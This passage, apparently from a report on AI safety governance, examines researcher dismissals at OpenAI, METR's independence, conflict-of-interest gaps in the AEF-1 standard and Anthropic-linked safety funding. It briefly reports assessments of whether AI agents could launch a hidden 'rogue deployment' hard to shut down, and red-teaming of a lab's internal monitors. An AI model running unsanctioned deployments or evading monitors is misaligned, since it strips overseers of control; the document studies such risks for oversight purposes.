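These rules are much clearer than what Korbak described, and they would protect an approved employee who talks to Apollo about an approved subject. They would do little for an employee with a complaint about their manager, because that person is unlikely to use a channel that involves the company from the start. Such an employee might prefer Transluce's arrangement. Transluce can take disagreements with the company to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, the same committee to which the three researchers had sent their letter, and will give the committee its findings unredacted. But Transluce negotiated this route for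 its own disputes, and OpenAI staff have no obvious way to use it.

The rules also cover only the embedded assessors. OpenAI does not appear to have published a general policy on how its employees may talk to outside safety groups, so a researcher who has lunch with someone from Redwood still has to guess what they are allowed to discuss.

### Did the dismissals frighten people?

Most public information about how colleagues reacted comes from the three researchers themselves. They wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and to work as they used to, and Wang urged staff to take a stand. Forlini describes a debate inside the company, but there was no mass protest like the one that brought Altman back in 2023.

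The quiet could be explained by fear, trust in OpenAI's investigation, or uncertainty about what had happened. OpenAI continued to publish uncomfortable research, including the November study of monitorability that had Korbak's name on it. This offers little reassurance, because the company had approved the study, and the letter was about conversations that nobody approves line by line. The best evidence would be the number of times OpenAI's staff contacted METR, Apollo and similar groups in the months before and after October. The evaluators could count these contacts, but their agreements might not let them publish the result.

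METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. It presumably knows how Korbak communicated with it and whether this was unusual. It may have kept quiet because it had promised confidentiality, didn't want to take sides in a personnel dispute, or needed OpenAI's cooperation for its next assessment.

### The four questions

The community already held its standard before the dispute began. On 29 September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outsiders need the same access as employees, because tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's leaders had promised nearly the same access. The disagreement was over who decides what a researcher may tell an outsider. The three researchers relied on their own judgement and on checks with their managers, while OpenAI wanted contact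 to go through channels it controls. If the company's account is right, though, they may simply have broken rules that most of the community would also accept.

Korbak and Balesni defended themselves on the grounds that their job required close contact with outsiders. They also considered confidentiality binding, so they denied sharing secrets rather than trying to justify it. Wang's case differs because the reason she says she was given had nothing to do with outside groups.

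All three lost their jobs, but they don't seem to have expected to. Balesni believed senior people supported his work, and Korbak thought he was following the rules. Kokotajlo knew what he might lose when he refused to sign, so his decision is better evidence that someone would uphold an outside standard even if it meant losing something. Korbak, Wang and Balesni did knowingly choose to publish the letter, which could put off future employers but probably raised their standing among safety researchers.

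By then the three researchers were no longer on OpenAI's payroll, but the organisations best placed to judge their conduct still depended on the company for access. METR had more assessments to negotiate, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, which had just dismissed one of Apollo's founding members.

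## METR and the independence of outside evaluators

METR's silence about Korbak's dismissal is hard to interpret because companies decide whether METR sees their unreleased models and internal documents. METR has still publicly criticised companies several times, within limits the companies helped to set.

### What METR accepts and refuses

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It began inside the Alignment Research Center and became a separate organisation in late 2023. According to METR, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have worked with it on trial risk assessments.

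*Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the organisation's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and says that nobody should claim METR audited either model. By 2026 companies were showing METR unreleased models, including their raw chains of thought, and unredacted risk reports. Personal contact still helps METR get access. For example, an Anthropic employee started the project in which a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*.

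METR has to keep a lot of secrets in return. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which apply to METR's relationships with labs and its funding as well as to models. Companies have some reason to be careful about what they share, because attackers stole one of METR's keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

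METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it does accept free use of their models, which it calls "significant free tokens", for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, once listed its openness to some donations from individual lab employees among its conflicting incentives. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Even without this money, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

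METR's conflict of interest policy commits the organization to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest. Staff must imagine publishing every detail of a possible conflict, then ask whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less. The test is demanding, but METR's own staff judge how the outsider would react.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares the Constellation offices with some lab staff. Friendships are harder to give up before an assessment than shares, which an evaluator can sell.

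### The review that found Anthropic's evidence inadequate

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed that part of the report in May and did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and cited its own earlier research showing that people are bad at answering such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

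METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if Anthropic's report had been its only evidence.

Anthropic planned changes to the report in response. METR then wrote a second review based on how it expected the revised section to read, published both reviews, and recommended the original to readers. It also promised another review if Anthropic's final version differed in any way that affected its opinion. METR's list of updates, which runs to early November, includes no such review, which suggests that Anthropic did roughly what METR expected.

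METR normally exchanges drafts with the companies it reviews. During its 2025 pilot review of an earlier Anthropic report, both the report and the review went through several revisions. These exchanges can improve a company's argument, but they also let the company fix an embarrassing mistake before the public hears about it. Publishing the original review largely solves that problem.

In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic did address partial automation. It told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic had its own reasons to measure this, so it may not have been responding to METR's criticism.

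*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put its central estimate of the speed-up just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold by July. Without METR, the public would not have known that Anthropic was less sure in private than in public.

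### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

In February and March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes METR's terms with the AI companies in unusual detail. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report. They got a courtesy copy of it a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after reading their comments. Under some earlier agreements, METR needed a company's approval to publish at all.

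Any company could also leave without the public finding out, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its information. If a fifth company had joined, done badly and withdrawn, the published report would have named the same four participants and looked more reassuring than it should have. Nothing suggests this happened, but readers have no way to check.

METR admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgement calls. It challenged redactions only when they seemed important enough, and mentioned them in the report only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any careful evaluator would drop a weak claim, so leaving out such claims is a problem only if METR held flattering claims to a lower standard.

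METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. That probably made it easier for four competitors to take part, but it made the report less useful to their employees. A Meta employee who read it would learn that the whole industry had a problem, but not whether Meta's was worse than Google's.

One reader commented that METR needs its relationships with the companies more than they need its evaluations. That was probably true in the spring, but by October Amodei and Altman had both publicly promised to let outside evaluators in, so expelling METR would have been embarrassing.

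### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give ongoing, employee-like access to a team such as METR's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how the company trained its models. He cited as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

On 15 October, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. The company could, however, require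 them to redact sensitive findings.

METR began working at Anthropic on 12 August. Over eleven weeks, it used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held around 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

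Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states this in its opening lines, because METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether redactions mattered to its findings. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, it wrote that readers had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

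Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. This is a serious argument, since people who want AI to slow down should not want labs to learn how to speed it up. But the same details could also embarrass Anthropic or hurt its business, and the company alone decides what to remove.

On 27 November, a British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. The company declined to give it the missing material, even though the members were asking about a risk that Anthropic itself called serious. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK office, acknowledged in reply that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this "a trade-off".

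The terms would have helped Joan only partly. If METR had been working inside her company, its staff might have seen that the safety tool missed a third of her test cases. The company could have cut that figure from METR's report, but METR could have told readers that the company had removed something important.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, announced on 18 September, was the consulting firm Accenture, not METR. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays for the evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said pooled or government money would be better but did not yet exist. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

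Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic's money, but a falling-out between them would be awkward, and Accenture promotes the benefits of AI to its own clients. METR has no such business to protect, but it would lose much of its most valuable work if AI companies denied it access. An evaluator that refuses all payment from AI companies can therefore still depend on them more than one that is paid.

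### Is METR a meaningful check?

Four days after Amodei's essay, the blogger Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The most serious objection was to METR's social ties. Gyges wrote that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would have to withdraw, and that the same should apply to the accountant's managers. Under such rules, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

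METR's disclosure confirms the first half of this argument, that strong ties exist. It does not show whether the people who assess Anthropic have such ties or how close those ties are. METR could answer much of Gyges's argument by stating, for each assessment, how many assessors had a close friend or partner at the company, without naming anyone.

Gyges also thought METR was far too small, with about 35 employees and only a fraction of them evaluating models. METR's website now lists 25 technical staff, so the joke that it could barely fill a poker table is unfair. But two and a half people among some 5,300 at Anthropic is only one evaluator for every 2,100 employees. They could study one question for eleven weeks, but were far too few to notice most of what went wrong at the company. METR itself has complained of being "woefully under-resourced", in a statement quoted in Häggström's *The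 situation we are in*.

The free tokens are another problem, because the labs sell tokens and METR's could be worth millions of dollars. An evaluator needs to use a model to test it, but free tokens for unrelated research are harder to justify, and METR could probably pay for some of them with its $71 million in new commitments. Gyges also traced some of METR's past funding to donors who had invested in Anthropic.

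Gyges listed METR's lack of legal power last, but it may be the best objection. Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, and METR's staff know this, whereas a bank can't expel its government supervisor. Amodei compared only the practice of placing outsiders among employees and did not claim that METR had a regulator's powers, so Gyges goes too far in calling the comparison a malicious lie. The comparison was still misleading, because a bank supervisor's authority comes mostly from the law rather than from working inside the bank.

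Some people at METR have their own doubts about the language of auditing. Cotra (2026), who works there, wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in a personal capacity in late September, arguing that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" had got ahead of the science. Nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, so auditors have no accepted standard to apply. Cotra wanted companies to publish the evidence so that others could debate it. Six weeks later, METR had to publish its own assessment without most of the best evidence.

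Government evaluators could have firmer rights of access. Draft EU rules would give the European Commission every level of access that a company gives its own employees, including to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). An official with that power could publish a harsh report on a company and still have access the following year.

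### The gaps in AEF-1

METR belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that has called for companies to use "meaningfully independent" embedded evaluators. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman mapped the members' links to AI companies and their investors in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), and asked how people would feel if oil companies had such ties to the groups that judged them. People involved in the forum replied by pointing to its 19-page independence standard, AEF-1. He read it and five days later published a list of loopholes in it, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

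The AEF-1 checklist has a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or who hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

One of the evaluators in METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there. METR's checklist missed this conflict, recording "No" for simultaneous employment, but METR disclosed the job talks in the same report. Disclosing them was better than omitting them, but METR should have taken the evaluator off the assessment, since someone who wants to join a company has an obvious reason to please it.

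Bak-Coleman's other example is more troubling. Tom Cunningham, the economist who had complained about OpenAI's reluctance to publish critical research, later joined METR and contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his old job at OpenAI. Former employees might be too harsh on a company because of a grievance or too kind because they have friends there, so readers should know about their past employment.

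AEF-1 also has a general requirement that evaluators clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A conscientious evaluator could read this as covering both cases, which makes the gap smaller than Bak-Coleman suggests. But people fill in checklists by answering the specific questions on them, and the forum could close the gap by adding a few words to the checklist.

The standard is also weak on personal ties. It covers shares held directly by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant, but has no specific question that would reveal shares an evaluator had given to a sister. The field is too small for a rule covering every friendship, but a rule covering housemates, partners and close relatives would be workable.

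AEF-1 bars a company from controlling its evaluator but doesn't expressly forbid control by a competitor. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, took an investment from Anthropic in 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

Bak-Coleman also objected that AEF-1 doesn't address evaluators' hope of future access, or require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies. Disclosure does little about the hope of future access, because every evaluator who wants to be invited back has the same conflict and everyone already knows it. Only a right of access that doesn't depend on the company would remove the conflict.

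### How auditors manage

Financial auditors take payment from the companies they audit, often for decades, which METR would not do. The public sees an auditor's opinion but very little of the evidence behind it, so Anthropic's redactions would look fairly ordinary in a financial audit.

Other rules make the auditor's position tolerable. In the United States, neither an auditor working on a client's accounts nor the auditor's spouse may own the client's shares. Anyone on the team who starts discussing employment with the client must report it and step aside. The partner in charge must hand over the audit after five years. A listed company can dismiss its auditor, but it must tell investors promptly and hire another, so it can't make the silent exit that METR offered. A public regulator also inspects auditors' work, including evidence that shareholders never see.

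METR could adopt the rules on job talks and rotation immediately, but it can't create the regulator or the legal duty to have an audit, which matter more. Anthropic has sold shares to the public since November, so an auditor must check its accounts every year, but nobody has to check its statements about the risk of losing control of its models.

### The four questions

In June 2025, before these disputes, METR published its opinions on what companies should share about risk. Its standard, which differs from the companies', is that a conclusion should be sound and outsiders should be able to see what supports it. Anthropic agrees in principle but puts its trade secrets first.

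METR seems to hold itself to this standard. It told readers to prefer the harsher of its two reviews, opened its November assessment with the redactions, and disclosed a job discussion that made it look bad. But it also chose to hold back in the Frontier Risk Report, which shows that it will compromise a little to keep companies taking part.

Evidence that METR has sacrificed much is harder to find. It gives up money from AI companies and donations from their employees, and its staff could earn more at a lab. But it doesn't appear to have lost any access by criticizing Anthropic in May, since Anthropic gave it much more access three months later. That is encouraging, although both of METR's reviews of Anthropic's case on automated research accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR told a company that its newest model was too dangerous to keep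 using.

METR depends on AI companies for access and free tokens, and some of its staff are close to people who work there. Because it depends on several companies, it could survive a quarrel with one more easily than a quarrel with all of them.

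## Who pays for safety research outside the companies

METR refuses money from AI companies, but a group with that policy can still depend on donors who own shares in those companies. Dustin Moskovitz, the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits, and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor, were early investors in Anthropic. Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, its founders and staff could become bigger donors than either of them.

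### Coefficient Giving and the smaller funders

Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna give mainly through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, their fortune supplied most of its roughly $7 billion, much of which went to other causes, such as global health. A LessWrong analysis quoted by Longterm Wiki estimated that from 2017 to 2024 it gave about $336 million to AI safety, or 12% of its giving and an average of $42 million a year. The true figure is probably higher because some grants aren't public.

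The grants vary a lot in size. A 2025 list from Open Philanthropy includes $1.6 million in general support for SeedAI and $37,000 for SecureBio to improve its tests of AI models.

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Coefficient Giving has admitted to holding "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Nobody seems to have measured that share reliably. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical article from 2026, gives a percentage, but it describes the same sum as AI safety grants since 2017 in one place and as gifts to all causes since 2011 in another.

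The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs, has several evaluators decide its grants. Each estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant, and a formula combines the estimates, so applicants don't have to win over any particular evaluator. But the fund is still exposed to one donor's finances. Tallinn has attributed past limits on his giving to cryptocurrency prices and the difficulty of selling assets.

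Government money is sometimes mixed with company money. The Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025, has increased its total support for alignment research to £27 million and chosen its first 60 grantees. Its backers include Canada's AI safety institute, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Amazon, which owns Amazon Web Services, is also a large investor in Anthropic.

The Frontier Model Forum, the frontier developers' trade body, also has a fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million, including Apollo Research, which now assesses OpenAI from inside the company.

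Some older foundations have no such connection, but their grants can be small. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants totaling $450,000 for meetings of leading scientists from around the world.

### The coming money from Anthropic

In January 2026 Anthropic's seven co-founders promised to give away 80% of their wealth. In March Transformer estimated the pledge at $37.8 billion. By November it was worth $112 billion at the price Anthropic set for its share offering. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't decided who will get the money or when.

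About half of Anthropic's employees have joined its share donation programme. The company adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each share that newer employees pledge. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion, which the company would match with about $53 billion in shares. Anthropic has also put 5% of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns.

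All of this rises and falls with the share price:

| Share price | Fund, staff pledges and matches | Founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| $41.50 (half the offering price) | $68 billion | $56 billion |
| $83 (offering price) | $136 billion | $112 billion |
| $87.64 (23 November) | $144 billion | $118 billion |
| $95 (early on the first day) | $156 billion | $128 billion |

Each $1 rise in the share price adds about $1.6 billion to the fund, pledges and matches combined. That is almost five times what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in eight years.

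Most of the money may go to causes other than AI safety. ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that global health and animal welfare charities hope for a share, and that many employees can't sell or donate most of their stock until next spring. Even so, 1% of the staff pledges and matches would give AI safety about $760 million, more than twice those eight years of grants.

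The founders can give away shares without giving up control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, although a separate trust can choose most of the board. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that a founder keeps a say in those votes while holding just 2% of their original ordinary shares.

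The matching shares that Anthropic gives to charity carry no vote. Dario Amodei also has an irrevocable right to vote the shares of two charities (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). A charity can therefore depend heavily on Anthropic's success but have very little influence over how the company behaves.

Groups that might receive the money have different conflict-of-interest rules. Transformer reports that Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large labs. Transformer found no published policy on gifts from lab employees at the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Transformer's own publisher doesn't currently accept such gifts, but it has taken money from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and could handle some of Anthropic's new wealth.

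Coefficient Giving also manages other people's donations and invites anyone who wants to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch. Semafor calls it a favourite of Anthropic executives. If many Anthropic employees gave through it, AI safety would have more donors, but the same few grantmakers would still choose the recipients, so a researcher they had already turned down would be no better off.

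### What Moskovitz and Tallinn own

*One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit in early 2025. They did not want to profit personally from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

This leaves the most important question open, though the couple could easily answer it. Future grants to Anthropic's critics will depend partly on Anthropic's share price if the nonprofit is Good Ventures, the couple's foundation and Coefficient Giving's main source of money, but not if the nonprofit pays only for malaria nets.

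Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, invested in Anthropic after Amodei approached him in early 2021. The stake has since made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026).

Both investors now want AI development to slow down or stop. Moskovitz told the *Times* that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. Tallinn told the BBC in December that AI training "needs to stop" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). A halt would probably reduce the value of their shares, so neither is simply saying what suits his investment. Their grants would be better evidence of what they want than their interviews, especially if the grants paid for work likely to bring about a slowdown.

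### Holden Karnofsky's position

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy before he led the rewriting of Anthropic's scaling policy. Many of the groups that comment on his work have received money from Open Philanthropy. He is also married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

There is no public evidence that he has influenced Coefficient Giving's grants since joining Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reached the same conclusion but claimed that nothing would prevent him from doing so. Outsiders can't easily verify that claim, because organisations often keep their conflict-of-interest rules private.

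Coefficient Giving could address this by saying whether Karnofsky advises on grants or sees applications, and whether staff who used to report to him may decide on grants to groups that assess Anthropic. The last of these is the hardest to deal with, because grantmakers already know roughly what the person who trained them thinks, so he doesn't need to ask them for anything.

Karnofsky may matter more in the future as a donor. If the founders hold equal stakes, his wife's pledge was worth about $16 billion at the offering price, nearly 50 times Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024. Coefficient Giving's rules would not apply to money the couple gave away themselves, so the groups they supported would need their own.

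### When a fund depends on one share price

Suppose a charitable fund has $1 billion, with 70% in the shares of one AI company and the rest in assets that keep their value. If the share price halves, the fund loses 35% of its value and is left with $650 million. If it gives away a tenth of its assets each year, its annual grants fall from $100 million to $65 million.

Now suppose the fund supports an evaluator that costs $10 million a year, and the evaluator finds a serious fault in the company's newest model. If publishing the finding cut the share price by 10%, the fund would lose $70 million, seven times the evaluator's annual budget.

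The evaluator's director can do the same arithmetic without a call from the fund, and knows that friends at other nonprofits would lose their grants too. An honest director might therefore ask for one more check before publishing. That would be reasonable if the director also asked for one more check on good news, but most people are quicker to accept findings that cause no trouble.

The fund could also affect what the public hears even if every evaluator were impartial. Some evaluators are more alarmed than others. If the fund's staff find the calmer ones more sensible and renew their grants more often, the alarmed ones will run out of money. After a few years the remaining evaluators will be more reassuring on average, although none of them has changed their mind.

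If Joan took her finding about the faulty safety tool to a group that this fund supported, the group might treat her fairly. But she would have good reason to worry that it wouldn't, and that worry might keep her from going.

Selling the shares would solve much of the problem, because a diversified fund loses little when one company has a bad year, but Anthropic's staff mostly can't sell yet. In March, buyers were struggling to find staff who wanted to sell, apparently because many employees thought the company was worth more than its valuation. Selling also wouldn't end a donor's friendships or gratitude.

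Some charities close to effective altruism have already lost a major donor in this way. They had counted on grants from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022. Some recipients faced demands to return money. Such demands are unlikely with gifts from Anthropic's staff, who earned their shares legitimately in a company with real revenue. However, a fall in the share price is quite possible, and it would affect the next year's grants much as FTX's collapse did.

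### A trap that nobody designed

An essay posted on the EA Forum in March 2026 argued that effective altruists were losing their ability to judge AI companies without anyone having intended it. It compared this to Moloch, the blogger Scott Alexander's name for the force that makes competitors produce results none of them wants. Its argument goes as follows:

1. Effective altruists decided that AI safety was one of the world's most important causes.
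2. This drew many of them into AI companies.
3. Some of those companies, especially Anthropic, became enormously valuable and made their employees rich.
4. The employees will give much of this money away through advisers and funds that effective altruists built.
5. Some of it will go to groups that evaluate the companies it came from.
6. Donors will tend to favour work that is compatible with Anthropic's continued operation, such as tests that feed into its safety policy. Groups that want it to stop, such as PauseAI, will get little.

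The author thought effective altruists would find this unusually hard to notice. A malaria charity can discover that it was wrong by counting deaths, but a donor can't count the AI catastrophes that a grant prevented, and has to rely on expert opinion about which work is useful. Many of those experts work for AI companies or for groups funded by the same donors.

The author accepted that a community is entitled to pay for what it believes in, but said that funding becomes capture once it makes a group less able to reach conclusions that would hurt the funder, even if the group currently has no such conclusion to publish. The author compared this to a drug company paying the institute that tests its drugs, which is a bad arrangement even if the drugs work.

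This definition is useful, but nearly every organisation with a large donor would meet it to some degree. Whether meeting it is a serious problem depends on how much the donor's interests are at stake and how easily the group could find another donor.

The essay also raised several objections to its own argument:

- Anthropic's employees have different opinions, and some may give to its critics, as some employees of drug companies do. The author replied that the argument needs many of them to agree, but not all.
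- Governments and older foundations are spending more on AI safety, and could make Anthropic's money less important.
- Coefficient Giving may have good safeguards that the author didn't know about. The essay asked insiders to explain them.
- Moloch isn't quite the right comparison, because these people are cooperating rather than competing. The author thought regulatory capture was closer.

One commenter pointed out that the donors may have agreed with each other before any of them became rich, because Anthropic attracted people who already believed in its approach. This selection effect makes their agreement more sincere, but the evaluators are no more independent as a result.

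The author predicted that over the next five years, money from Anthropic shares would grow to more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits. The author also expected groups that had recommended binding limits on AI development to grow more slowly than the rest. METR's budget would grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR found a lot of government or other non-industry money. The author would accept being wrong if more than half of the funding came from outside the industry and research by these groups had led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

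These predictions are better than none, but they don't separate the possibilities very well. If Anthropic shares supplied 45% of the money and non-industry sources 55%, the prediction about concentration would come true, but half of the author's condition for being wrong would be met. Groups that want binding limits might also grow slowly because donors honestly think they are ineffective. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation to serve Anthropic's interests, but the refusal alone isn't enough to tell whether she is right.

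### Do grantees criticise the labs?

Open Philanthropy faced similar suspicions before it changed its name. One of its employees responded on the EA Forum by listing about 30 examples of its staff and grantees criticising frontier AI companies. Most were posts on X, but the list also included the 2024 "right to warn" letter, which several grantees had signed, and a safety index for which some grantees had graded the companies.

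Readers soon found mistakes in the list. Oliver Habryka asked whether Kelsey Piper, who broke the story of OpenAI's exit agreements, belonged on it, since *Vox*'s Future Perfect section had never named Open Philanthropy as a funder. The employee checked and withdrew Piper and another Future Perfect journalist, Sigal Samuel.

Habryka also questioned the inclusion of Eric Neyman, who worked at the Alignment Research Center. This time the employee replied that Open Philanthropy had funded the centre before and would again. Habryka accepted this, but recalled that the centre had avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a while because of conflicts of interest.

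The corrected list disproves any claim that taking this money keeps people quiet about AI companies in general. At least one item was a critique of Anthropic's research. But the employee called it a convenience sample, and six of the links led to posts by Adam Gleave of FAR.AI. The list also couldn't include criticism that someone had decided not to publish.

The more plausible worry is that grantees criticise some companies less than others. In a discussion of how much Anthropic stock effective altruists owned, an EA Forum commenter feared that they might criticise Anthropic too little, criticise OpenAI too much, or skew their policy proposals in Anthropic's favour. Testing this would require counting criticisms of each company by grantees and by comparable people without grants, and allowing for how badly each company had behaved. If grantees criticised Anthropic less than the others did,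 but OpenAI just as much, that would support the commenter's fear.

### Tallinn's case for investing

When critics on LessWrong attacked Anthropic's early investors, Tallinn replied in the comments. He said his policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and he gave three reasons why it was hard to improve on.

The first was that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. He thought that if he had refused, Anthropic would have raised as much from venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. He also gives more when he is richer. Finally, his donations are most needed if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares are likely to do best.

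The last reason is the strongest, and it supports a concentrated fund like the one in the hypothetical case. Such a fund works like insurance because it has the most money when the danger is greatest. A diversified fund would be more independent but might be too small when safety research most needed the money.

Tallinn conceded it was plausible that having safety-minded investors had helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he wasn't sure. He also accepted some of the criticism from a school of decision theory in which people should choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons as they do. On that view, it might matter if every such investor refused to invest, even if one person's refusal changed nothing. Still, when he imagined a world where he had declined, it didn't seem obviously better to him.

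Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these discussions, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not rely on that decision theory, which he doubted applied well to humans. He mainly wanted to avoid signalling approval of Anthropic's plans or taking part in something he thought increased the risk. Another important reason was that owning shares might bias what he thought and said about the company.

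Tallinn's three reasons concern what his money does in the world, so they don't address Dai's worry that owning shares would bias his own judgement. Tallinn's investment may have paid for a lot of useful research and also made him a less reliable judge of Anthropic, although his call to stop training suggests that he hasn't become very loyal to the company.

### How to tell whether money changed a finding

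The best evidence that a donor influenced an evaluator's findings would be documents showing that the evaluator reached one conclusion, heard from the donor, and then published a different one without having learned anything new. Such documents rarely become public, and they wouldn't exist if the evaluator had guessed what the donor wanted.

An experiment could test whether Anthropic-linked money affects how reviewers judge safety evidence. Researchers could give reviewers the same safety report under different company names, then compare reviewers whose groups receive that money with those whose groups don't. If the funded reviewers accepted the evidence more often only when the report had Anthropic's name on it, the money or their ties to the company would be a likely cause. The field may be too small for this experiment. If 30% of the funded reviewers and 50% of the others called the evidence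 inadequate, the study would need more than 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The end of the restrictions on selling Anthropic shares will create another opportunity to test whether funding affects evaluators' judgements. Someone could collect their judgements of Anthropic and OpenAI now, before most of the money from share sales arrives, and again two years later. Any change in Anthropic's behaviour during that time should affect all evaluators' opinions. If only those who had received the new money judged Anthropic more favourably than before, that would be fairly strong evidence that the money had influenced them.

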